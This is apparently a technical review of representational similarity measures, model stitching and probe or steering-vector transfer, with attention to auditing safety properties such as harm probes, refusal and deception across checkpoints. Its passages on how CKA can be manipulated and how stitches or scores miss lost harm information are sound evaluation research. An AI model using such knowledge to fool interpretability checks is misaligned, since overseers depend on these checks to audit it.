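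Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with random matrices that had between ten and 250,000 columns. By their formula, ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, while the debiased version stayed near zero. They then compared two image networks with recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For magnetic recordings from outside the skull, ordinary CKA was equally high whether the pictures were in the right order or shuffled, and debiased CKA was zero in both cases. For brain scans, debiased CKA was zero after shuffling and slightly positive in the right order. The ordinary score had mostly reflected the general structure of the recordings, not the response to each picture.

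For a single pair of layers, debiasing and shuffling give nearly the same answer. But debiasing doesn't correct for a search over layers, and only some scores have a debiased version. Researchers can combine the two methods by applying the shuffle test to the debiased score.

### What calibration did to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. Part of their evidence was that better language models seemed more similar to image models, though neither kind had learned from the other.

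Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of images and captions. They compared language models from three families with image models from five, using the best pair of layers for each of the 204 combinations. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance levels differed widely between models. They then correlated each score with the capability of the language model.

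| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the trend in the global scores disappeared, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

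After calibration, all 204 combinations still scored above chance on both global and neighbour measures, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. Calibration removed most of the evidence that global agreement grows with capability, but a correlation of 0.45 remained. The figures also depend on the choice of models. The RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA on centred data, went from 0.92 to 0.31 on a smaller set of models.

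Their further claim, that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are, has weaker support. It rests on a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs. This version gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near zero. But if almost every pair counts as distant, the tables of pairwise similarities contain little besides the diagonal, and real agreement would be hard to detect. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable across samples of 10,000 images, while a version focused on close pairs still varied slightly more with 30,000. The near-zero calibrated scores came from 1,024 inputs, so the null result isn't surprising.

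Treny Ortega found that text models agreed more on the layout of disciplines than on neighbours. The study used a debiased CKA, so width doesn't explain the global agreement. The finding doesn't contradict the result of Gröger and colleagues, because the study compared only text models and measured how much they agree, not whether agreement grows with capability.

In May 2026, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy offered another explanation for the effect of width in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They doubt that calculations with independent random entries apply to trained models, whose activations are highly structured. They assume instead that each input has a set of attributes that is the same for every network, and that each network gives every attribute its own direction and strength, and adds noise. Attribute directions can overlap less in a wider network, so the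 attributes interfere less with each other and two wide networks agree better. Across 30 models, the overlap between attribute directions fell with width, but the overlap between the embeddings didn't. They also predict that strong models will share neighbours even when their global geometry differs, because inputs with many attributes in common are close in every model.

The objection applies to the random-number illustration more than to the calibration. Shuffling preserves the structure of each model's real activations and breaks only the pairing between models. When Gröger and colleagues compared trained image models of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the shuffled threshold rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88). Reduced interference may still explain some of the real agreement above that threshold.

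Whether capability brings agreement at all is also in question. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same task. For a simple linear network, they derive the correlation ρ between what the two copies learn:

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)), for α > 1

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data and α is the number of training examples per input dimension. With equal amounts of signal and noise, ρ is 0.91 for 11 examples per dimension and 0.50 for two, and it falls to zero as α approaches 1. At that point the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, noise included. With even fewer examples agreement partly recovers, so it doesn't simply grow with the amount of data. Nonlinear networks trained on real data showed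 the same dip, measured by how well nearest neighbours in one network predicted those in the other. Better performance on new data didn't always go with closer agreement.

Two networks can thus learn the same task, from the same source, and still have low similarity because of noise in the training data. These were small networks, and large language models may behave differently. Bangachev and colleagues found a related effect in language models, which agreed more on common words than on rare ones. A low score on prompts full of rare words may reflect how little each model learned about those words.

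### Baselines for two checkpoints

The similarity between two checkpoints of one model should be judged against the amount of change that training causes anyway, rather than against a shuffled baseline. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so a shuffling test will nearly always find the two related, with the smallest possible p-value. It would do so even if training had erased the model's representation of harm, because the representations of topic, language and sentence structure would still match.

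The most direct baseline is to fine-tune the base model again on the same data with a different random seed and compare the two fine-tuned models. If their CKA is 0.97, a CKA of 0.97 between models fine-tuned on different data gives no evidence that the data mattered.

A repeated run doesn't show whether a change is specific to the training data, since both runs use the same data. To test this, one can fine-tune the base model on harmless text, with the same number of steps, learning rate and prompt format. If safety training and the same amount of training on cooking recipes both lower the similarity to the base model to 0.95, the drop is an effect of fine-tuning in general and shouldn't be attributed to safety training.

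Unrelated concepts provide a baseline within the same two checkpoints. If the harmfulness directions from before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the researcher can measure the same similarity for sentiment, verb tense or topic. Values around 0.8 for these would mean that harmfulness had moved along with the whole space. This comparison needs no extra training, but the directions for the control concepts should be about as easy to estimate as the one for harmfulness, because a direction estimated from fewer or noisier prompts will seem to move more.

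The number of control runs limits how well they can rule out chance. If a fine-tuned model differs from the base more than four harmless fine-tunes do, there is a one in five probability of that result by chance. Reducing the probability to 5 per cent takes 19 controls. Few teams can afford that many for a large model, so they should report the individual control values instead of claiming significance.

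### Planting a known change

A baseline shows how large a difference has to be before it stands out, but not whether the score would respond if the concept of interest changed. To test that, one can make the change in a copy of the activations and recompute the score.

The table compares a hypothetical model with altered copies of itself, assuming enough prompts to make chance effects negligible. The original model's activations vary along three uncorrelated directions with variances of 10, 5 and 1, and the lowest-variance direction encodes harm.

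| Change in the copy | CKA | Procrustes | Mean CCA | Original harm probe on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of equal variance replaces harm | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.667 | Guesses at random |
| The harm direction changes sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | Gives inverted scores |
| The strongest direction doubles in size | 0.941 | 0.958 | 1 | Works as before |

In the first row, the CKA is (10² + 5²)/(10² + 5² + 1²), or 125/126 (0.992), the Procrustes similarity is 15/16 (0.938) and the mean CCA is 2/3. The copy has no harm information left, so even a new probe could not recover it. Deleting the harm direction instead of filling it with noise raises the CKA to 0.996 and the Procrustes similarity to 0.968.

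The second row is the toy model's flipped harm axis again, and a newly trained probe would still work perfectly. The third change doesn't affect the harm axis, yet it lowers CKA seven times as much as losing that axis does. CKA therefore ranks these changes in the wrong order for someone who cares about the harm probe. Procrustes ranks the first and third correctly, but not by a wide margin.

The same test works on real activations. The researcher computes each prompt's coordinate along the harm direction and shuffles these values among the prompts, leaving everything else unchanged. This keeps the variance in that direction but breaks its connection with harm. Correlated directions may still carry some of the information, so the researcher should train a new probe to check that it is gone, then compute the score between the original and altered activations. If the score drops by 0.008 and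 repeated training runs differ by 0.02, the score can't detect the loss, and a high score between two checkpoints doesn't show that the information about harm was preserved.

### Deleting components from BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt ran a test of this kind on language models in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the weakest. Before the deletions, a linear probe classified the sentiment of film reviews with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the altered layer differed from the original more than BERT models trained from different seeds differ from each other.

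| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

CKA did not detect when the probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to stronger directions, was the most sensitive measure, but it also responded to differences in random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two models trained from different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA easily distinguished corresponding layers from others, and Procrustes could distinguish layers four or five steps apart.

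Ding and colleagues checked whether larger representational differences went with larger differences in accuracy. Procrustes was always close to the best measure. In the tests where components were missing, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA. In tests that varied the layer for the same sentiment task, it was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA.

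Another of their tests is relevant to the repeated-run baseline. It used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same weights with different seeds. The copies performed alike on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of tricky ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Differences in activations on the *ordinary* sentences correlated with these differences in accuracy, at 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. Variation between seeds therefore partly reflects real differences in behaviour. A change no larger than the difference between two repeated runs can still matter if the runs themselves differ in something important.

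The correlations were much weaker when the models also differed in their pretraining seeds. They were between 0.20 and 0.24 for accuracy on sentences with antonyms and at most 0.12 for accuracy on sentences with numbers, so none of the three scores would have been much use for finding the less accurate models.

### Outliers and shifted groups

The tests on BERT showed that a score can stay high after an important loss. Davari and colleagues show the opposite, that CKA can collapse when nothing important has changed. They copy a set of activations, leave a fraction ρ of the points where they are, and move the rest a distance c in one direction. For ρ up to one half, as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

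(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²) · √D

where m is the average of the points that stayed, x is a centred activation and D is the participation ratio. The formula also covers the case of one point separated from all the others. For 1,000 prompts, an effective dimension of 50 and an outlier of typical length before the move, the limit is √50/999, or 0.007. The other 999 activations are identical in the two sets, and CKA is still almost zero.

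A very large first-token activation that both models share pushes CKA towards 1, while an outlier that only one model has, or that falls on different prompts in the two models, pushes it towards 0. Either error can be detected by recomputing the score without the few activations that have the largest norms.

Shifting a large group of prompts can also lower CKA without changing a probe's scores. Suppose fine-tuning moves all harmful prompts, half of the total, in a direction at right angles to a harm probe's weights. The probe's scores, and therefore the margin between the classes, stay the same. But CKA can fall as low as 0.07 if the average of the unmoved group accounts for 1 per cent of the typical squared length and D is 50. Davari and colleagues point out that such a shift does not affect the next layer if that layer's weights are also at right angles to the shift.

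The shift would matter more in a transformer, because a very large shift would make RMSNorm shrink everything else the next layer receives. A safety researcher would also want to know about a shift in all harmful prompts, even if it doesn't change the current probe's output. The collapse of CKA is misleading only if someone reads it as a loss of information about harm.

Davari and colleagues also adjusted whole networks to make CKA high or low with little change in the networks' behavior. CKA therefore can't be used as evidence when someone has a reason to manipulate it. The result doesn't show how often misleading values occur by accident, because training doesn't normally optimize for CKA.

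### Twenty-four measures on one benchmark

Which of two measures scores better can depend on the planted change, so conclusions from a single test don't generalize far. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of the tests use models that differ only in their random seed, and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. A third checks whether similarity within a network falls as layers get further apart.

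The remaining three tests use groups of models trained in deliberately different ways. Some groups learned from correct labels and others from partly or fully random ones. Some had training data with a shortcut, such as an added marker that gave away the answer, while for others the marker was unreliable. Some trained on altered copies of the inputs as well as the originals. A good measure should score two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

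No measure was best in every setting. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph networks. Even among language models, results varied by test. The table shows some results for BERT models trained to judge film reviews. The first and last columns are correlations. The others measure how well a score separates the groups, with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Differences in predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered training text | Layer order |
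|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, matrices scaled to equal size | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, original sizes | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The two Procrustes rows differ only in preprocessing. Scaling both matrices to the same size lowered the separation of models trained on random labels from 0.86 to 0.49, so much of the difference between those models was in the overall size of their activations. Klabunde and colleagues take this to suggest that preprocessing deserves as much attention as the choice of measure.

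The shortcut test is the closest to a safety question, because the models perform the same task using different cues. For the image network in the same comparison, CKA and both versions of Procrustes separated the groups perfectly. For BERT, the best of all 24 measures scored 0.64, and CKA scored only 0.38, even though it ranked first overall on language models. A high average rank is therefore a poor reason to trust a measure on this question.

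The benchmark covers only the last layers of classifiers, and its largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters. A team that wants to know whether two chat models refuse for different reasons would do better to build its own test. It could train several small models to refuse based on the request's meaning and several others to refuse whenever a certain phrase appears, then check whether the chosen score separates the two groups.

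## What a successful stitch between two networks shows

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, which similarity scores don't show. It joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and checks whether the result still performs the task. Experiments have found that a stitch can succeed even when the two networks use entirely different information. Researchers had often taken success to mean that the networks represent their inputs alike.

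### The procedure and its choices

The sender is the network that supplies the first layers, and the receiver is the one that supplies the last layers.

1. Freeze both networks, so that their weights can't change.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. For an input x, let f(x) be the sender's activation at its cut and r(x) the receiver's own activation at its cut. Let g be the receiver's remaining layers.
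3. Fit a simple map T that turns f(x) into an input for g.
4. Run the stitched network g(T(f(x))) on new inputs and compare its performance with that of the intact receiver, g(r(x)).

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the stitched network's loss minus the receiver's own loss. A penalty near zero counts as success.

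The family of maps determines which differences the stitch ignores. If T can be any rotation, a rotation between the two networks costs nothing. Most studies allow any affine map, T(a) = Wa + b. In transformers they apply the same map to every token, and in image networks they apply it at every position in the image, which is called a 1×1 convolution. Researchers also choose the two layers, the data for fitting the map and the objective. The two main objectives are

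task-loss matching: minimize the average of loss(g(T(f(x))), y), where y is the correct answer

direct matching: minimize the average of ‖T(f(x)) − r(x)‖²

Direct matching needs no labels. Ordinary least squares finds the best affine map, and orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared the two objectives on image networks that differed only in their random seed. On one of these networks, ResNet-20, task-loss matching preserved almost all of the accuracy at most layers and 80 per cent of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed completely at several. Results like these favour task-loss matching if accuracy is the goal, but they don't show that it measures similarity.

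### How a map can succeed without matching anything

Suppose the receiver refuses harmful requests. Its activation at the cut is (±2, ±1), where the first coordinate records harm and the second records length, as in the earlier toy model. Its later layers produce a refusal when the first coordinate is positive, and their confidence grows with that coordinate's size. The sender has a single coordinate s, which is +1 if the request contains the word "bomb" and −1 if it doesn't. In the fitting data, every harmful request contains the word and no harmless one does.

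| | Receiver's own activation | Task-loss map | Direct-matching map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (2, 1) | (50, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Harmful, short | (2, −1) | (50, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Harmless, long | (−2, 1) | (−50, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Harmless, short | (−2, −1) | (−50, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Both stitched networks classify every request correctly. Task-loss matching only has to get the sign of the first coordinate right, and larger values lower the loss further, so training can push activations to values such as (50, 0) that the receiver never produces itself. Direct matching keeps activations close to the receiver's normal range. Its fitting error also shows that the match is incomplete, since direct matching explains only 80 per cent of the variance in the receiver's activations.

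Neither map shows that the sender detects a word rather than harm. On a request for help with poisoning someone, the intact receiver refuses, but both stitched networks comply. If someone swapped the labels in the fitting data, task-loss matching would learn (−50s, 0), and the stitched network would be just as accurate on the swapped labels.

The same thing can happen with more classes. If a sender's activations form ten tight clusters with linearly independent centres, a linear map can send each centre to any chosen point in the receiver's space, regardless of how the sender separates the classes.

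### The original case for stitching

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the stitching layer for image networks. The receiver, AlexNet, had an error rate of 43 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Connecting another network's layers to it with no map gave an error above 99 per cent. With a fitted map, a sender trained on the same photographs gave an error of 43 per cent at the first convolutional layer and 50 per cent at the fifth. A sender trained to recognize places also gave 43 per cent at the first layer, but 65 per cent at the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers compute generic features and later ones become specific to the task.

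Bansal and colleagues argued that stitching has four advantages over CKA. It ignores features the receiver doesn't need, such as added noise, which a map can discard but which lowers CKA. The stitching penalty has meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy. Stitching also has a direction, so it can show that one representation works in place of another but not the reverse. Finally, researchers can decide which transformations to ignore by choosing the family of maps. For example, shuffling the positions in an image representation leaves CKA unchanged, but a 1×1 convolution can't undo the shuffle.

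In one test by Bansal and colleagues, two networks learned to classify small photographs, one from labels and the other mostly from unlabelled images. CKA between corresponding layers varied from 0.35 to 0.9, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. In another test, the first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. They took such results as support for what they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

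To check that the map wasn't learning the task itself, they also stitched untrained networks into trained ones. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the sender has to supply something useful. But the label alone would be enough to pass this control.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, give theoretical support for a link between stitching and geometry. They bound the loss that stitching adds in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity that CKA computes after centring. The bound holds only if the later layers don't greatly amplify small changes in their input. It lets one infer from similar geometry that a stitch will work well, but it doesn't support the reverse inference.

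### Stitching distant layers

Bansal and colleagues joined only corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image networks and, for all 256 ordered pairs, stitched every layer of the first network (the sender) into every layer of the second (the receiver). Stitching a sender layer into nearly any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier gave accuracy near 90 per cent, though they had expected high accuracy only between layers at similar depths. Untrained networks mostly scored low, except at a few early layers, where the map could undo the random layers' small effect.

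The toy example suggests why stitching works backwards, from a late layer into an earlier point in the receiver. A late layer has already separated the classes, so an affine map can easily extract the class and convert it into a signal that the receiver's remaining layers will classify correctly. When an early layer is stitched into a late one, the classes aren't yet separated and the receiver has few layers left to separate them.

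Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitch was "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, but the distances weren't large enough to confirm this suspicion.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten small vision transformers on the same photographs, then tested whether each score could find the right layer. A layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer in the same position when compared with a network trained from a different seed. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

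| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy of the stitched network | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, by fitting error | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Guessing | 13 | 8 | 13 | 8 |

Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the receiver's own activations from those that task-loss matching produced. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started as the identity and needed no changes. Direct matching produced familiar activations whenever its stitched network was accurate.

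Task-loss matching fails partly because many layers reach almost full accuracy, so small differences decide which one ranks first. But a score that is nearly the same for most layers is still a poor way to compare them. Direct matching passes the first test almost automatically, because the identity map reproduces a layer exactly. Between two transformers, its result of 12 per cent by accuracy is barely better than guessing, which is a reason for caution with language models, since they are also transformers.

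Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful as evidence of *dissimilarity*, because if even such a permissive method fails, the receiver probably can't use the sender's activations. But training may also have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues got the most stable results by starting from the direct-matching solution, so a failure is more convincing when training started there.

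### Colour, birdsong and random noise

Direct matching addresses the unfamiliar activations, but the sender may still use different information from the receiver. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to classify the images by colour, with the digit irrelevant to the label, and another to classify them by digit, with the colour irrelevant. They then fitted the stitch on images where each digit always had the same colour. Stitching the colour network into the digit network worked at every layer, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

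The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, using only plain patches to fit and test the map. Accuracy was 100 per cent at every layer, compared with 99 per cent for the intact receiver on its own task. They also replaced the sender with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class. When they stitched these clusters into a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent from the third of six possible joins onward, compared with 76 per cent for the intact receiver on real photographs.

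Unlike in the usual procedure, the stitched network in these follow-ups no longer performs the receiver's original task. The follow-ups show what a map can do, but not how often this happens in ordinary comparisons. The first experiment is closer to ordinary use because both networks could solve the task used to fit the stitch. It is also more worrying for safety, because two models might refuse the same test prompts for different reasons.

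Stitching an ImageNet network into a birdsong classifier gave 15 per cent accuracy at the first join. The stitched network outperformed the intact birdsong classifier, which scored 78 per cent, only at the last join, just before the final classification layer, where it reached 88 per cent. At that join, the stitching map and the classification layer together are little more than a linear probe on the ImageNet network.

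Smith and colleagues also question whether stitching can rank representations. Stitching in representations from the colour network improved the digit network, but at some layers the reverse was also true. If improvement meant that the sender's representation was better, each representation would be better than the other. A stitched network can outperform its receiver because the stitching map itself performs useful computation.

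This matters when researchers infer from the stitched network's accuracy that two networks share representations, but not when someone only wants to build a working network from parts of existing ones. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) explores that second use.

### Fitting the map on inputs that look identical to the sender

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a way to detect when two networks rely on different cues. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activation nearly matches its activation on the original. The new image keeps what the sender responds to but can lose everything else. They fit the map on these new images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and test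 it on ordinary images.

If the sender responds only to colour, the new image may have the right colour but no digit. A receiver that relies on the digit will respond differently to the two images. The map learns the response to the new image, so the stitched network fails on ordinary images. Using the correct labels as the target removes this protection, because the label stays the same however the receiver responds to the new image.

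In the main test, the sender was trained on photographs in which a coloured pixel indicated the class, while the receiver was trained on unaltered ones. With ordinary stitching, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers, even when direct matching was used, which confirms that realistic activations aren't enough. With the new images, agreement quickly fell to chance.

The method detects when networks use different cues, but a low score may have other causes. Agreement also fell, though less sharply, between networks that differed only in their random seed. Ordinary image networks can respond idiosyncratically to artificial images, which would lower the score even if the networks used the same cues on real ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check the scores against, and they tested only image classifiers.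 Applying the method to language models would also require a new way to generate inputs, because text tokens can't be adjusted gradually like pixels.

### Exchanging part of an activation in both directions

An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, exchanges only a part and requires the exchange to work both ways. Each model gets its own rotation, Q_A or Q_B, up to a scale factor. The first k rotated coordinates are meant to hold everything that affects the behaviour under study. To transfer them from an activation a in model A to an activation b in model B, compute

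b′ = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B b + D Q_A a]

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Model B then continues from b′, and its behaviour should match what model A would have done. Grant trains the rotations on exchanges from A to B, from B to A and within each model, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

In one experiment, small recurrent networks had to produce as many tokens as they had just been shown. An ordinary stitch worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, whose output varied in only two dimensions, while the two-way exchange needed about four. A stitch only has to produce one activation that works for each outcome, and it can use information from parts of the sender's activation that don't affect the sender's own behaviour. The exchange is stricter because the transferred part has to work with the rest of the receiver's activation.

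Grant notes that the method isn't guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity. It also might not detect that two networks rely on different cues. If one network identifies a class by colour and another by shape, their signals for the class might be exchangeable in both directions as long as colour and shape always agree. Detecting the difference requires inputs where colour and shape conflict.

Grant also applied the method to copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Exchanges between two toxic models were more accurate than exchanges between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but exchanges between two non-toxic models did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. An auditor who had only non-toxic models to compare against could therefore have missed the toxic one.

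### Stitching language models

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues stitched together small language models that used one of two nonlinear functions, GeLU or SoLU. They connected the models' residual streams with a linear map fitted to predict the next token. GeLU activations worked better in SoLU models than SoLU activations did in GeLU models, and Brown and colleagues suggest that GeLU activations may contain more useful information.

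As a control, they stitched each model to itself, where a perfect map would leave performance unchanged, and found that GeLU models were harder to stitch into than SoLU models. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from how hard it is to fit a map into each receiver rather than from what the sender represents.

Brown and colleagues' second experiment used no fitted map. They took the fine-tuned copies of BERT mentioned earlier, which perform alike on ordinary sentences but very differently on tricky ones, and selected the ten best and ten worst on the tricky sentences. They then joined layers from different copies directly, which is reasonable because all the copies started from the same weights. On ordinary sentences, joins within either group lost almost no accuracy, while joins between the groups lost significant accuracy when more than about three quarters of the layers came from the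 first model. CKA also separated the groups at these layers. A direct join is a good first test for two checkpoints of one model, because there is no fitted map that could hide a difference.

Equal next-token loss after stitching is very weak evidence about whether the stitched model preserves refusal or deception. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the fitting text belongs to a refusal, and the stitched model's loss on those tokens is 5 higher than the receiver's. The average loss rises by only 0.00005. Minimizing average loss therefore does almost nothing to make the map carry over whatever controls refusal, and the test would not detect that it was missing.

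Fitting the map on refusals creates the opposite problem. A base model that rarely refuses may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests. A map fitted by task-loss matching can convert that distinction into the signal that makes a chat model refuse. The stitched model would then refuse correctly, even though the base model had no comparable signal.

What a successful stitch shows also depends on where the cut is. If the chat model's middle layers determine whether it refuses, a stitch before those layers only has to pass on the content of the request, so its success doesn't show that the sender represents refusal.

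A more informative test would be to fit the map by direct matching on general text that contains no refusals, then measure refusal on new harmful and harmless prompts. These should include harmful prompts without alarming words and harmless prompts with them. For deception, the test prompts should include cases where a deceptive model would behave differently from an honestly mistaken one.

| Control | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
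|---|---|---|
| Use a more restricted map, or none for checkpoints of one model | Whether success depends on the map's freedom | Low rank alone is weak protection, since a rank-2 map can suffice |
| Stitch the receiver to itself | How much performance imperfect fitting costs | The cost may differ for another sender |
| Use an untrained sender | Whether the map learns the task itself | A sender that supplies only the label passes |
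| Use random clusters, one per class, as the sender | How well the label alone can do | A real sender may do better for reasons unrelated to the behaviour |
| Test behaviours absent from the fitting data | Whether the match extends beyond what the map learned to reproduce | The receiver's later layers may produce the behaviour themselves |
| Stitch in both directions | Whether each model can use the other's activations | Both directions can succeed with different cues |

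## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

A safety team with a harmfulness probe for one model may want to use it on another without labelling new examples. Moving a probe or a steering vector only requires one direction to keep its role in the new model, whereas stitching tests whether the receiver can use the sender's whole activation. The same kinds of map can move a single direction, as long as researchers treat probes and steering vectors differently.

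### The procedure

Suppose the vector comes from model A and the team wants to use it in model B.

1. Run the same neutral texts, such as encyclopedia sentences, through both models and record the activations h_A and h_B. The texts carry no labels for the concept.
2. Fit a map h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty α‖M‖_F², which keeps entries small where the texts say little about them. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection.
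3. Compute R² on new neutral texts and, separately, on texts that involve the concept.
4. Move the vector into B by the rule for its type, and scale it to suit B's activations.
5. Compare the result with B's own vector for the concept and with a random vector of the same length.

A map fitted on labelled examples could learn the concept from them, which is the same problem as fitting a stitch on refusals. Fitting the map on neutral texts avoids this, but harmfulness hardly varies in encyclopedia sentences, so the map can fit well overall and still be poor in the harmfulness direction. Ridge regression makes this worse because it shrinks the map most in directions where the texts vary little.

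### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

A steering vector δ is a change in an activation. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped activation moves by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ

so a steering vector goes through the forward map. A probe is a way of reading an activation. To use it in B, one first has to estimate A's activation from B's, which takes a reverse map h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. The probe's score is then

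w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

so a probe goes through the transpose of the reverse map. The constant w·c shifts every score equally. It leaves AUROC unchanged, but the alarm threshold has to move with it.

If M is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so Nᵀ equals M and the two rules agree. They also agree in direction if M combines a rotation with scaling by the same factor in every direction, but not for any other invertible map.

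In the toy model, let A store (harm, length) and let B store (harm + 3 × length, length). The two hold exactly the same information, because each one's stored values can be computed from the other's.

| Vector in A | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probe (1, 0) | (1, −3), which reads harm | (1, 0), which reads harm + 3 × length |
| Harm steering vector (4, 0) | (4, 0), which raises harm by 4 | (4, −12), which raises harm by 40 and lowers length by 12 |

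With a threshold of zero, the wrongly moved probe flags both long prompts and neither short one. Its cosine with B's own probe is 0.32. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the models represent harm differently, when the difference comes from moving the probe with the wrong rule.

With ridge regression, moving a probe from A to B by this rule gives the same probe as training one on B's activations to predict A's probe scores on the neutral texts, with the same penalty.

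### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models introduced earlier, mainly for truthfulness and sentiment. Before transferring directions between models, they asked whether the same direction works for both probing and steering within a single model.

They varied the constant λ in the covariance-adjusted probes described earlier. A small λ means a strong adjustment, and a very large one gives the mean difference Δμ. They tried 13 values from τ/1000 to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, along with Δμ itself, and used each direction as both a probe and a steering vector. Stronger steering has larger effects overall, so they measured how far each intervention shifted the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences and compared steering effects at an equal shift.

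Probes worked best with λ near τ in all six combinations of model and concept, but steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference, Δμ. For truthfulness, the direction at τ changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as Δμ did. Gemma's Δμ for truthfulness barely worked as a probe (AUROC 0.60), but it still steered the model.

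In toy model B, the probe and the steering vector also point in different directions. The probe is (1, −3) because it must subtract the length mixed into the first coordinate. Steering doesn't need that correction, so the mean difference (4, 0) is the right vector to add.

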